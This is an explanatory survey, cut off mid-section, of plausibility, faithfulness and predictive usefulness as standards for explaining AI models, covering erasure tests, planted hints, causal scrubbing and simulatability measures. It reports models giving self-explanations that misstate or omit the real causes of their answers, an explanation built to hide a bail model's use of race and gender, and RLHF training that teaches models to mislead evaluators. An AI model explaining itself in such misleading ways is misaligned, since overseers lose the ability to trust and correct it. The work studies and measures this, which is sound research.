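# Plausibility, faithfulness and predictive usefulness as standards for explanations of AI models

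## What do plausible, faithful and predictive mean?

An explanation of an AI model is an account, in words, pictures or numbers, of why the model gave a particular output or how it works in general. People want explanations because most widely used models do not follow rules that a programmer wrote. Developers train them on large amounts of data, which produces millions or billions of numerical weights that nobody can simply read as reasons. A doctor, judge or engineer who relies on a model's output therefore often depends on an explanation of where it came from.

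Researchers often judge explanations of AI models by three standards. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to the people who read it. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. Predictive usefulness is how much it helps an observer predict or detect what the model does. An explanation can do well on one standard and badly on the others, so it is a mistake to assume that meeting one means meeting the rest.

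### Models and the explanations they write

Chatbots run on language models, which are programs that learn from a very large body of text to continue whatever text they receive, one short piece at a time. To turn input text into output text, a language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, layer after layer. Each list records the state of the computation at that point.

Language models can also write out reasons for their answers. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, give the example of an arithmetic problem in which John has five apples and gives two to Jane. A model may answer only "3", or it may first write that John starts with five, gives two away and has three left. The working that a model writes before its final answer is its chain of thought. A self-explanation is the reasons a model gives a reader for its answer. Agarwal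 and colleagues count chains of thought as self-explanations, but the terms are worth separating because working written before an answer can shape it, while reasons composed for a reader may come afterwards and have played no part in it.

Researchers use counterfactual inputs, which differ from the original in some respect, to test whether a feature of the input mattered. Suppose a model rates the review "The movie was boring but visually ok" as negative. A researcher can replace "boring" with "great" and run the model again. If the rating changes to positive, the word probably mattered, whatever reasons the model gave.

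### Plausibility and faithfulness

The usual definitions come from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), an opinion piece about natural language processing (NLP). It defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. A recent survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), uses the same terms and adds that a plausible explanation may seem logical to its audience whether or not it is correct.

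Plausibility depends on who is reading the explanation. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024) note in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* that a graph of how relevance spreads through a network's layers may make perfect sense to a developer and none to a layperson. Faithfulness depends only on the explanation and the model. In another of their examples, an explanation claims that a model judges the mood of film reviews mainly from words like "the" and "a". This sounds absurd and may be wrong, but the model may really rely on those words because of some accident in its training data. If so, the explanation is faithful, and developers need it even though it sounds absurd.

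Faithfulness is also much harder to establish than plausibility. Researchers can test plausibility by asking people whether an explanation convinces them. They cannot observe a model's decision process directly, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out, so they must rely on indirect tests that may each capture a different aspect of it.

Faithfulness and plausibility had other names before these terms became standard. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, distinguished "descriptive" explanations, which match the model as closely as their format allows, from "persuasive" ones, which match it less closely in order to suit the user's preferences and knowledge. Herman worried that researchers who grade explanations by how users respond will end up rewarding those that fit the users' mistaken beliefs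 about the model. "Persuasiveness" is still used as a synonym for plausibility.

"Fidelity", an older synonym for faithfulness, is ambiguous. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) defines it as how accurately a simple, readable model imitates the outputs of an opaque one, which is a matter of prediction. *Evaluating Explainable Methods for Predictive Process Analytics* (2020) distinguishes external fidelity, or agreement in decisions, from internal fidelity, or agreement in how the decisions are reached. Only internal fidelity corresponds to faithfulness as the term is now used, so an older paper that reports "high fidelity" may have shown just that the outputs match.

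Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger of confusing plausibility with faithfulness using recidivism prediction, which estimates whether an offender will commit another crime. A judge sees a model's prediction together with an explanation, and believes that the explanation shows how the model reasoned. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here. For example, a model might rate a defendant as high-risk because of his neighbourhood, while the explanation attributes the rating to his earlier convictions. If the judge had known about the neighbourhood, she could have set the rating aside, and the defendant's lawyer could have contested it. If the explanation had looked odd, she might have asked questions, and with no explanation she would at least have known that she didn't know the model's reasons. The convincing explanation gives her a reason to stop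 looking, so the sentence rests on a ground that nobody in the courtroom has examined.

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built a bail model that used race and gender, then generated an explanation that left both out and still matched 98.2% of the model's outputs. They asked law students whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Of those who saw this explanation, 88% said they would, compared with 9.1% of those who saw the model's actual rules. The study split 41 participants across four versions, so each percentage comes from about ten people, though the gap is very wide.

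Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree, although the judge's case makes it sound all-or-nothing. An explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information. It will fail to match the model on some input, and anyone who wants to call it unfaithful can find that input. They propose asking instead whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a given task or range of inputs. Calling an explanation unfaithful without qualification is then shorthand for saying that it misstates what mainly drove the output.

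### Predictive usefulness

The third standard, predictive usefulness, grew out of a proposal for experiments with people. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) suggested ways to grade explanations when the experimenter has no particular end use in mind. In one of these, forward simulation, a person receives an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. For example, a good explanation of a bad diagnostic model lets a person predict its misdiagnoses.

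They also suggest counterfactual simulation, in which a person receives an explanation, an input and the model's output, and must name a change to the input that would produce some other output. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) made this easier to run on a large scale by having the experimenter edit the input and the person predict the model's new output. Simulatability is how well an observer who has the explanation can predict the model's outputs. Predictive usefulness also includes helping overseers detect things they need to know about, such as a model cheating on its task.

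Some researchers treat predictive usefulness as part of faithfulness. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs, and present their measure of predictive gain as a measure of faithfulness. Lyu and colleagues also list prediction among the sensible tests of faithfulness. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), by contrast, uses simulatability to measure how useful an explanation is.

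The disagreement is about whether models that give the same outputs must have the same reasons for them. Jacovi and Goldberg found that much of the work they surveyed assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Lyu and colleagues reject this assumption, pointing out that many sorting programs put any list into the same order by entirely different steps. Similarly, an explanation can reproduce a model's outputs without describing the steps the model took. Matching outputs are some evidence that the explanation has the steps right, and the strength of that evidence depends on what other steps would have given the same results.

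### A worked example

Consider an invented model that reviews code. Programmers send it patches, which are proposed changes to a piece of software, and it approves or rejects each one. A set of automatic tests also runs on every patch. The model approves a patch exactly when its author's account carries the mark "trusted", and neither the code nor the test results make any difference to it. Here are its last 1,000 decisions:

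| Author's account | Patches that passed the tests | Patches that failed the tests | Model's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 490 | 10 | Approves all 500 |
| Not trusted | 10 | 490 | Rejects all 500 |

Suppose someone explains the model by saying "it approves patches that pass the tests". This explanation is plausible because a sensible human reviewer would look for passing tests. Lyu and colleagues describe the extreme form of such an explanation, in which one asks people for their own reasons and presents them as the model's.

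The explanation is also predictive. An observer who relies on it correctly expects the model to approve the 490 trusted patches that passed and reject the 490 patches from other accounts that failed. The observer is wrong about the 10 trusted patches that failed, which the model approved, and the 10 passing patches from other accounts, which it rejected. That makes 980 correct predictions out of 1,000. Someone who knew only that the model approves half of all patches, and guessed "approve" every time, would get 500 right.

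The explanation is also unfaithful, as a counterfactual input shows. If a patch that failed the tests and was rejected is resubmitted from a trusted account with identical code, the model approves it, whereas the explanation predicts another rejection. The past record hardly shows the problem because the false and true explanations predict different decisions for only 20 of the 1,000 patches. Whether the false explanation remains 98% accurate on new patches depends on whether trust and test results stay correlated.

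Treating each standard as a plain yes or no gives eight combinations, and every one of them can occur.

| Explanation | Plausible | Faithful | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It approves patches that pass the tests" | Yes | No | Yes |
| "It approves patches from trusted accounts", read by someone who knows how the project works | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same sentence, read by someone sure that the model studies the code | No | Yes | Yes |
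| "It goes by information about the author" | Yes | Yes | No |
| A printout of all of a model's weights | No | Yes | No |
| A moral principle that a model states and does not follow | Yes | No | No |
| The bare verdict, offered as the reason | No | No | Yes |
| "It approves patches whose authors have short surnames" | No | No | No |

The remark about "information about the author" is true as far as it goes and easy to believe. But it does little to help an observer predict the model's behavior, because it doesn't specify which information matters or in which direction.

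Lyu and colleagues give a printout of a model's weights as an example of an explanation that is perfectly faithful but not at all plausible to any audience. Predictive usefulness, like plausibility, depends on the observer. A computer could run the weights and reproduce every output, but a person reading the printout could not work out a single one.

Faithful explanations can fail people in less obvious ways. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, examined models in which a selector highlights some words of a text and a predictor sees only those words and gives the answer. Researchers had accepted the highlights as faithful because the predictor provably receives nothing else. But the selector could choose an answer itself and signal it through the highlighting, for example by highlighting words near the start of the text for one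 answer and near the end for another. A user who reads the highlighted words for their meaning would then learn nothing about the decision. On a set of news articles, a separate program recovered the models' decisions from the pattern of highlighting alone in 35% to 42% of cases, compared with 25% for random guessing. Jacovi and Goldberg do not take this as proof that the predictors used the pattern, only as a sign that nothing rules it out.

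Mayne and colleagues found a case in which a model stated a moral principle but did not follow it. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight on, explaining that when the numbers were equal it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, the model chose to swerve into the men. The explanation was misleading, because anyone who believed it would have predicted that the model would go straight on again. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

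An explanation can score well on prediction merely by leaking the model's answer, or in the extreme case by being the answer, which Lyu and colleagues discuss as a trick. Jacovi and Goldberg's opinion piece has a more instructive example. They imagine a system that claims to mark the important words in a text, but marks random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would get better at spotting the model's errors because the odd-looking explanations would make them suspicious, even though the marks would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

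These distinctions matter more when AI systems write the explanations that people use to oversee other AI systems. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, examine a tool in which one copy of a language model turns the model's activations into English and another copy turns the English back into activations. They argue that successful reconstruction shows that the text holds enough information to identify the activation, but not whether it describes the activation accurately. The process the text describes is too large for an overseer to check by hand, and the text's fluency affects only how plausible it seems.

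## How is each standard measured?

Researchers can measure plausibility by asking people to judge explanations, but they can test faithfulness only indirectly because there is no known correct explanation to compare against. Predictive usefulness is between the two in difficulty. Researchers can check whether an observer correctly predicts the model's output, but the score depends heavily on which inputs they choose.

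### Plausibility

Researchers usually measure plausibility by asking people to rate explanations or by comparing explanations with ones people wrote. The comparison is easy to automate when the explanation is a set of highlighted words. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) assembled seven collections of texts in which people had marked the words or sentences that supported the right answer. To score a model's highlight, they divide the number of words in both the model's highlight and the person's by the number in at least one of them. A score above 0.5 counts as a match. If a person marks five words and the model highlights four of those and nothing else, the score is 4/5, or 0.8.

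People don't fully agree about which words matter. DeYoung and colleagues compared the words annotators marked with those marked by the majority or in existing annotations, using a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and surplus words. The averages ranged from 0.62 to 0.87 across six of the collections. In the opinion paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues object that scoring against a single human explanation treats other valid ones as mistakes. For example, annotators judging whether a post is hate speech may give different labels and reasons because of their backgrounds and values. Evaluators also need raters with the right expertise, since a layperson may accept a medical explanation in which a doctor would spot an error.

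Better ratings or richer comparisons would still not show whether an explanation is faithful, because a highlight can match a person's marks perfectly while the model relied on other words. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose that people should not judge faithfulness at all, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also rule out scoring explanations using correct answers that people have supplied, because an explanation of a wrong prediction should show how the model went wrong. Lyu and colleagues add that agreement with human reasons would be evidence of faithfulness only if models reasoned as people do, in which case there would be little to explain.

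The rule also applies to how well people perform tasks with an explanation's help. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imagined system that produces heat maps, which score each word of the input by its importance to the model. The system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Suppose the model answers 100 trivia questions and gets 70 right. A user who always accepts its answers is right 70 times, while a user who rejects an answer whenever punctuation is highlighted rejects exactly the 30 wrong ones. The system is excellent by the measure of user performance, even though its heat maps are random.

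They conclude that users' performance shows only that plausible explanations tend to accompany correct answers. A system as extreme as theirs would need information about which answers were wrong, but a milder version only requires that a model's explanations tend to read worse when its answers are wrong.

### Erasure tests

Erasure tests measure faithfulness without human judges. If an explanation names certain words as important, researchers delete them and check whether the model's confidence falls. DeYoung and colleagues turned this into two formulas. Let m(x) be the probability the model assigns to its original answer given the full input x, and let r be the words the explanation names.

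comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Suppose a model rates the review "The movie was boring but visually ok" negative with probability 0.90, and the explanation highlights "boring". If the probability drops to 0.35 without that word, comprehensiveness is 0.55. If the probability is 0.85 when the model sees only "boring", sufficiency is 0.05. A faithful highlight should have a high comprehensiveness score and, despite the name, a sufficiency score near zero. A negative comprehensiveness score means that the model became more confident in its prediction after the highlighted words were removed.

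Some methods score every word instead of picking a few. For these, DeYoung and colleagues delete the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the drops in the model's confidence. They compared two such methods on film reviews. Attention weights are numbers inside the model that govern how much it draws on each word. LIME alters the input many times and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs. Attention agreed better than LIME with the words that people had marked (0.417 against 0.280, with random scores at 0.259). But deleting the words that attention ranked highest lowered the model's confidence by 0.129 on average, compared with 0.187 for LIME. An evaluator who relied on agreement with people would have chosen the method that was worse at finding the words the model depended on.

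Deleting words often leaves ungrammatical or meaningless text, which is a serious flaw in erasure. The model's confidence may fall because the input is strange, not because the missing words were important. Lyu and colleagues describe one attempted remedy, in which researchers also delete the supposedly important features from the training data and retrain the model. Image classifiers retrained this way still had decent accuracy with 90% of the input features gone, which suggests that strangeness caused much of the drop in tests without retraining. But retraining produces a different model from the one that needed explaining.

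*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) adapts erasure to models that users can reach only through text. In one example, a model rejects a candidate for a senior software job. The researchers ask it to make an edit of five words or fewer to the résumé so that it would accept the candidate, and it changes a degree in biology to one in computer science. They then submit the edited résumé in a new session, so that the earlier request can't influence the answer. If the model now accepts the candidate, the explanation passes. In another version, the model blanks out the words it needs for its answer, and the explanation passes if the model can no longer answer from what remains.

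Madsen and colleagues point out that a failure is less informative than a pass, because a different wording of the request might have produced an explanation that passed. They still consider it a significant problem if even one wording yields unfaithful explanations, because ordinary users won't try several. A pass shows that the edit changes the model's verdict, but not how the model got from the résumé to that verdict.

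### Planted hints and planted reasons

Researchers have no known correct explanation to compare a model's explanation against, so another way to test faithfulness is to plant a reason and check whether the explanation reports it. In a planted-hint test, they ask a model a question, then ask it again with a cue that points to one of the answers, such as a remark that an expert favours option B. If the model switches to B, the cue almost certainly contributed. Models' explanations sometimes give other reasons and don't mention the cue, which means they have omitted a cause of the answer.

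Researchers can also test faithfulness by training a model so that they know what it relies on. Lyu and colleagues describe a procedure that first shuffles the labels on a set of film reviews, so that nothing in the text predicts them any more. The researchers then change every article to "the" in reviews with one label and to "a" in reviews with the other. A model that does better than chance on these reviews must be using the articles, so a faithful explanation has to identify them. This test works only for an artificial task, and an explanation method that passes may still fail on a model trained on ordinary data.

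### Interventions inside the model

Erasure and planted-hint tests change a model's input and measure the effect on its output. Researchers with access to a model's activations can also change the computation partway through. The explanation they test this way is usually a simple algorithm that the network supposedly carries out. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as finding intelligible algorithms that are faithful simplifications of the low-level details. The method, also called causal abstraction, checks whether parts of the network play the same causal roles as the variables in the algorithm.

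Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* illustrates the method with a network that adds three numbers without error. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, stores their sum, and then adds the third. For the input 1, 3, 5, this algorithm stores 4 and outputs 9. For 4, 5, 6, it stores 9 and outputs 15. The researcher then reruns the algorithm on 1, 3, 5 but replaces the stored 4 with the 9 from the other run, so it outputs 9 + 5 = 14.

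The researcher then does the same to the network. She runs it on 4, 5, 6, copies the activations from the place that supposedly holds the stored sum, and puts them in the same place while the network runs on 1, 3, 5. An output of 14 is evidence that the network keeps the sum there. An output of 9 would suggest that the place has no effect on the answer. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. If they agree on all inputs, and every variable in the algorithm has a counterpart in the network, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

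These swaps can distinguish between explanations that fit a model's ordinary behaviour equally well. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a network that gives the right output on every normal input but departs from the proposed algorithm after a swap. In the code-review example, a researcher could copy the activations that supposedly hold the test result from a passing patch into a failing one. The verdict would not change, which would show that the explanation is false without waiting for an unusual patch to reveal it.

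A failed swap may also mean that the researcher looked in the wrong place. Stanford AI Lab acknowledges that the number of possible matches between variables and parts of a large network is astronomical. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) warns that even a successful match may rely on a mapping from the network's states to the algorithm's that is too entangled to give much insight into what the network does.

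Causal scrubbing, a method from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also swaps activations, but it replaces everything that a hypothesis implies is safe to replace. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* explains it with a small network that reads three numbers:

1. The researchers write the hypothesis as a diagram and match its steps to parts of the network. Here part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B checks the second number in the same way, and part D reports whether either check succeeded. The third number and part C supposedly play no role.
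2. They choose an input, such as 5, 6, 7.
3. They replace A's activations with those from another input that gives the same result on A's supposed check. The input 8, 0, 4 will do, because 8 is also greater than 3. They treat B and D in the same way.
4. They replace C's activations, and whatever else the hypothesis treats as irrelevant, with those from a random input.
5. They repeat this over many inputs and compare the network's performance with its normal performance.

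If the hypothesis is right, performance should not drop, because the replacements removed nothing the network uses. But if A uses the exact value of the first number, swapping 5 for 8 will reduce performance.

Earlier researchers often tested whether a part was irrelevant by setting its activations to zero. Redwood Research objects that this puts the network in a state it may never reach in normal use. Its own method, causal scrubbing, instead substitutes activations from another real input, which look normal but are unconnected to the current input. Redwood admits that scrubbing cannot eliminate every incorrect hypothesis, because it checks which inputs each part treats alike, and different descriptions can group inputs the same way. For example, a part that signals "3 or less" would pass as one that signals "greater than 3".

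### The assumptions beneath the tests

Jacovi and Goldberg surveyed faithfulness tests up to 2020 and found that the tests rested on three assumptions, which researchers rarely stated.

The model assumption is that models with the same outputs must reason in the same way. Sorting programs contradict it, because they can produce the same output using different algorithms. Tests that score an explanation by how well it reproduces the model's outputs rely on this assumption. Critics of attention weights have also used it, training models that copy another model's outputs but produce different attention maps. Under the assumption, such a pair of models is enough to show that the maps are unfaithful. Causal abstraction and causal scrubbing depend on it less, because they compare intermediate steps as well as outputs.

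The prediction assumption holds that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. It justifies giving an explanation method a lower score when its explanations change after a trivial edit to the input. Lyu and colleagues give the counterexample of two cat photographs that differ only in the length of the fur. A model may label both "cat" but rely on body shape in one and ear shape in the other. If so, faithful explanations of the two decisions should differ.

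Erasure relies on the linearity assumption that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. Suppose a review contains both "dreadful" and "awful", and either word alone would make the model call it negative. Deleting just one doesn't change the prediction, so that word wrongly appears to have played no part.

Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse these assumptions, and they object that researchers mostly use them to find one failure and then declare a method unfaithful. They suggest grading faithfulness instead, either by model and task or by region of input. Under the first approach, a method might be faithful enough for judging the sentiment of film reviews but not for answering questions. Under the second, a user could rely on the explanation of a particular decision even though the method fails on other inputs. They leave the formulas for both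 to other researchers.

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that the three assumptions fail for language models, so existing faithfulness tests do not suit self-explanations. The model assumption fails because output can vary randomly, so the same model can give different answers and reasons for the same input. The prediction assumption fails because models are sensitive to wording. A missing comma can change a model's answer, so two inputs that look the same to a person may not be similar for the model, and asking for an explanation can affect how well it performs. Erasure fails because a model may still label a review as positive after researchers have removed every word that expresses a feeling, or may refuse to answer when the text becomes too odd.

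The objections about randomness and wording seem to me reasons to repeat the tests and include harmless edits as a control, not to abandon the tests, and the paper's recommendations are mostly consistent with this. The objection to erasure is more serious, though the paper accepts that if an answer survives the removal of its supposed reasons, this is evidence that the explanation was unfaithful. Herrewijnen and colleagues want evaluators to consider actionability as well as faithfulness, meaning whether explanations help people make informed decisions and act on them. But they hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so faithfulness still needs to be measured.

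### Measuring prediction

In forward simulation, and in the version of counterfactual simulation where the observer predicts the model's answer to an edited input, the score is the share of predictions that match the model's outputs. A raw score says little in either case, because some models are easy to predict without any explanation. Researchers therefore measure accuracy twice, and the difference is the simulatability gain:

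simulatability gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation

A gain of five points means more when there was little left to gain. An explanation that raises accuracy from 90% to 95% has halved the errors, whereas a rise from 50% to 55% removes only a tenth of them. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible, which gives the normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

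NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A score of 1 means that the explanation makes prediction perfect, 0 means that it doesn't help, and a negative score means that it makes prediction worse. In their version, the researchers use five language models as observers and average the results. The observers see the model's original answer with or without the explanation, so an explanation that only restates the answer scores 0. This removes the crudest form of the leakage problem.

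In the code-review example, the false explanation, "it approves patches that pass the tests", raised the observer's accuracy from 50% to 98%. The NSG is (0.98 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.96, close to the maximum. The average hides a sharp split:

| Patches | Right without the explanation | Right with the false explanation | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 500 | 980 | 0.96 |
| The 980 where trust and test results agree | 490 | 980 | 1.00 |
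| The 20 where trust and test results part | 10 | 0 | −1.00 |

On the 20 patches that distinguish the false explanation from the true one, the false explanation is wrong every time, so an observer would do better by tossing a coin. The true explanation would score 1.00 in every row, but over the whole record it scores only 0.04 higher than the false one.

### Is prediction a test of faithfulness?

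Mayne and colleagues defend NSG as a measure of faithfulness by noting that LIME and related methods also rely on prediction, since they fit a simple model to the opaque model's outputs around a given input. Lyu and colleagues also accept predictive tests of faithfulness, but they advise researchers to guard against leakage and avoid human observers, who tend to confuse what the model will answer with what it should answer.

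The code-reviewer case is a better objection to NSG than the more obvious heat-map case, because the false explanation in that case does predict the model's output. The heat-map case bears on NSG only indirectly. Users of the heat maps learn when to distrust the model, but they don't learn what it will do with a different input, and random highlights would hardly help them predict that.

Mayne and colleagues found similar evidence when they replaced models' self-explanations with ones written by unrelated models that had given the same answer. Averaged by model family, the substitute explanations had an NSG of 28.0% to 33.2%, against 30.2% to 35.9% for the models' own. The researchers reasonably take the consistent gap as a sign that models have some private knowledge of themselves. But the substitutes provided most of the benefit, even though the models that wrote them had no access to the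 original model's computation. A high NSG is therefore weak evidence that an explanation describes the steps the model took.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, connects the two standards more strictly. It defines understanding a network's decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. Arbitrary inputs matter because the false account of the code reviewer predicts well on ordinary patches but fails when someone chooses patches to test it.

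### Which counterfactual inputs?

An explanation's score for predictive usefulness can depend entirely on which inputs the experimenter chooses. Suppose a code reviewer model rejects a patch that failed its tests and came from an untrusted account. The model rejected it because of the account, but an observer believes the false explanation that the failed tests were the reason. If the experimenter changes only the account, the observer expects another rejection, but the model approves the patch. If she changes only the test result, the observer expects approval, but the model rejects the patch again. If she changes both, the observer correctly expects approval, so a test that used only double changes would give the false explanation a perfect score.

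Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that the validity of their measure depends on this choice, and criticise several common ways of making it. Changing one feature at a time does not test whether an explanation captures how features combine. Random word insertions and unrestricted edits by a language model often produce irrelevant or incoherent cases, such as patients with medically inconsistent records. Inputs that differ too much from the original test what the model knows instead of how it reasoned. In an example they borrow from earlier work, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. The altered question asks whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. Predicting the model's answer requires knowing what it believes a dollar bill weighs, which the explanation does not include.

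One way to keep the test realistic is to use real cases. For each patient, employee or other record in a dataset, researchers look for existing records that differ in no more than two features. But real records also preserve the correlations that let a false explanation pass. Trust and test results agree for 98% of the patches in the code reviewer's history, so an experimenter who drew her cases from it would seldom find one that exposed the false explanation. Realistic inputs are the right choice for estimating how well an explanation will predict in normal use, but researchers need inputs that break the usual correlations to find out whether it is true.

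### The vanishing signal problem

Some faithfulness tests produce results only when a model makes a mistake, such as falling for a planted hint or making an error in its written reasoning. Such mistakes become rarer as models improve, which Mayne and colleagues call the vanishing signal problem. Suppose a hint changes an older model's answer on 300 questions out of 1,000 and a newer model's on only 5. The 300 cases give a good estimate of how often the older model's explanations mention the hint, but 5 cases are too few to give a good estimate for the newer model. A newer model could show no unfaithful explanations simply because the hints had stopped working. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Mayne and colleagues quote, that it had no viable dedicated evaluations for the faithfulness of reasoning.

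NSG avoids the problem because it doesn't need the model to make mistakes. A competent model should still change its answer when a relevant fact changes, and an observer can try to predict the change. But no one can perfectly predict a model that answers inconsistently, however good its explanations are. Mayne and colleagues ran two models repeatedly and estimated that even an observer who knew each model's most likely answer to every question could reach an NSG of only 77.8% for one and 91.0% for the other. NSG is also an average, as they acknowledge, so a good score may not be enough assurance when a single misleading explanation could do serious harm.

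## Do convincing explanations tell people how a model behaves?

Asking people whether an explanation convinces them is much easier than testing its faithfulness or predictive usefulness. But human studies since 2023 suggest that evaluators can't replace those tests with people's ratings, because convincing explanations aren't reliably accurate.

### Plausibility and prediction

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, directly measured the link between plausibility and prediction. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed that it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, and explained that people in Muslim-majority Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would infer that GPT-4 also thinks pork belly is hard to find there, but when the researchers asked whether it is, GPT-4 said no. The explanation is coherent and sensible about Morocco, but it leads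 readers to predict GPT-4's answer wrongly.

The study covered yes/no questions that require several facts, and a task in which the model picks which of two replies to an online post people preferred. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each explained their answers in two ways, by writing a chain of thought before the answer or by giving reasons afterwards. The researchers then tested each explanation in three steps:

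1. Language models wrote six to ten new questions that the explanation seemed to bear on.
2. An observer read the explanation and inferred how the model would answer each new question, or marked the answer as impossible to infer. People did this for the yes/no questions. GPT-4 did it for the other task, where it agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other.
3. The researchers put the new questions to the model and counted how often the observer was right, leaving out questions where no inference was possible.

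Observers were right 77% to 84% of the time on the yes/no questions and 85% to 93% on the preference task. Chains of thought did no better overall than reasons written after the answer. These scores don't show how much the explanations helped, because the study did not measure how well observers predicted without them. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* adds that comparison.

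People also rated how plausible each explanation was, based on its factual correctness and logical coherence. For each question, the researchers correlated the plausibility ratings of the four explanations with their predictive scores. The average correlation was 0.012 on one standard measure and 0.021 on another, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Different raters' plausibility scores correlated with each other at about 0.38, so raters agreed to some extent, and the predictive scores could have matched their ratings more closely.

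The predictive scores were also noisy. Only about six in ten of the new yes/no questions allowed any inference, so each score rests on roughly six answers. Noise pulls a correlation towards zero, but even if the true correlation were ten times the measured one, it would be only about 0.1 to 0.2.

Ratings may still help identify very bad explanations. When the researchers made a model justify an answer it had not chosen, observers' accuracy fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. Those explanations argued for wrong answers, so raters would probably have given many of them low ratings. The near-zero correlation applies to ordinary explanations of the same question, where an evaluator would most want help choosing. The models also date from 2023. Mayne and colleagues found that newer models' explanations improve prediction on average, but they did not test whether the more convincing ones improve it more.

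### Plausibility and faithfulness

Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail experiment showed that an explanation can convince readers and predict a model's decisions well while hiding the model's use of race and gender. Readers had no way to notice the omission, because a list of reasons can look sensible even when it is incomplete.

Agarwal and colleagues describe a similar danger in medicine. They imagine a model that predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy. Its explanation lists white blood cell count and serotonin levels, but the prediction depends on the number of days since the patient's last appointment. A physician who finds this explanation medically sensible may accept the prediction without checking further.

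In both cases the explanation leaves out the real reason. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tests whether people can tell which parts of a model's written reasoning matter when they can see all of it. The researchers took chains of thought that two openly available models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, had written for easy arithmetic problems. They deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model rewrite a later one. If the later sentence's meaning changed, the deleted sentence had influenced it. Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions about which of four earlier sentences had influenced a given later one.

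Participants were right 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and none reached 50%. Those with a scientific background or experience with AI did no better, nor did those who took longer. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, but that sentence was correct on only 10 of the 25, compared with about six expected from guessing.

One of the problems asks how far James runs in a week if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The model restates the problem, writes that it will break it down step by step, and later writes that each sprint is 60 metres. That last sentence changed only when the researchers deleted the remark about breaking the problem down, though a reader would naturally trace it to the restatement. It makes sense that the restatement was not needed, because the number 60 was still in the question.

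The example also shows that deleting a sentence can't reveal its influence if the same information appears elsewhere, just as erasure fails when a review contains both "dreadful" and "awful". Some participants may therefore have picked sentences that did matter. Scores were 37.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% for Qwen-3, so the average may not apply to other systems. Even so, participants often agreed on how the text worked, and their agreement was little evidence that they were right.

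### What training for approval does

Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect people's judgements of a model's outputs, train a second model to imitate those judgements, and train the first model to score well with the second. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes a model's mistakes harder to spot.

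In the question-answering task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Evaluators could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, a model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked and could run it on their own tests. The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew the programming language, and paid them more for correct judgements. Evaluators did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

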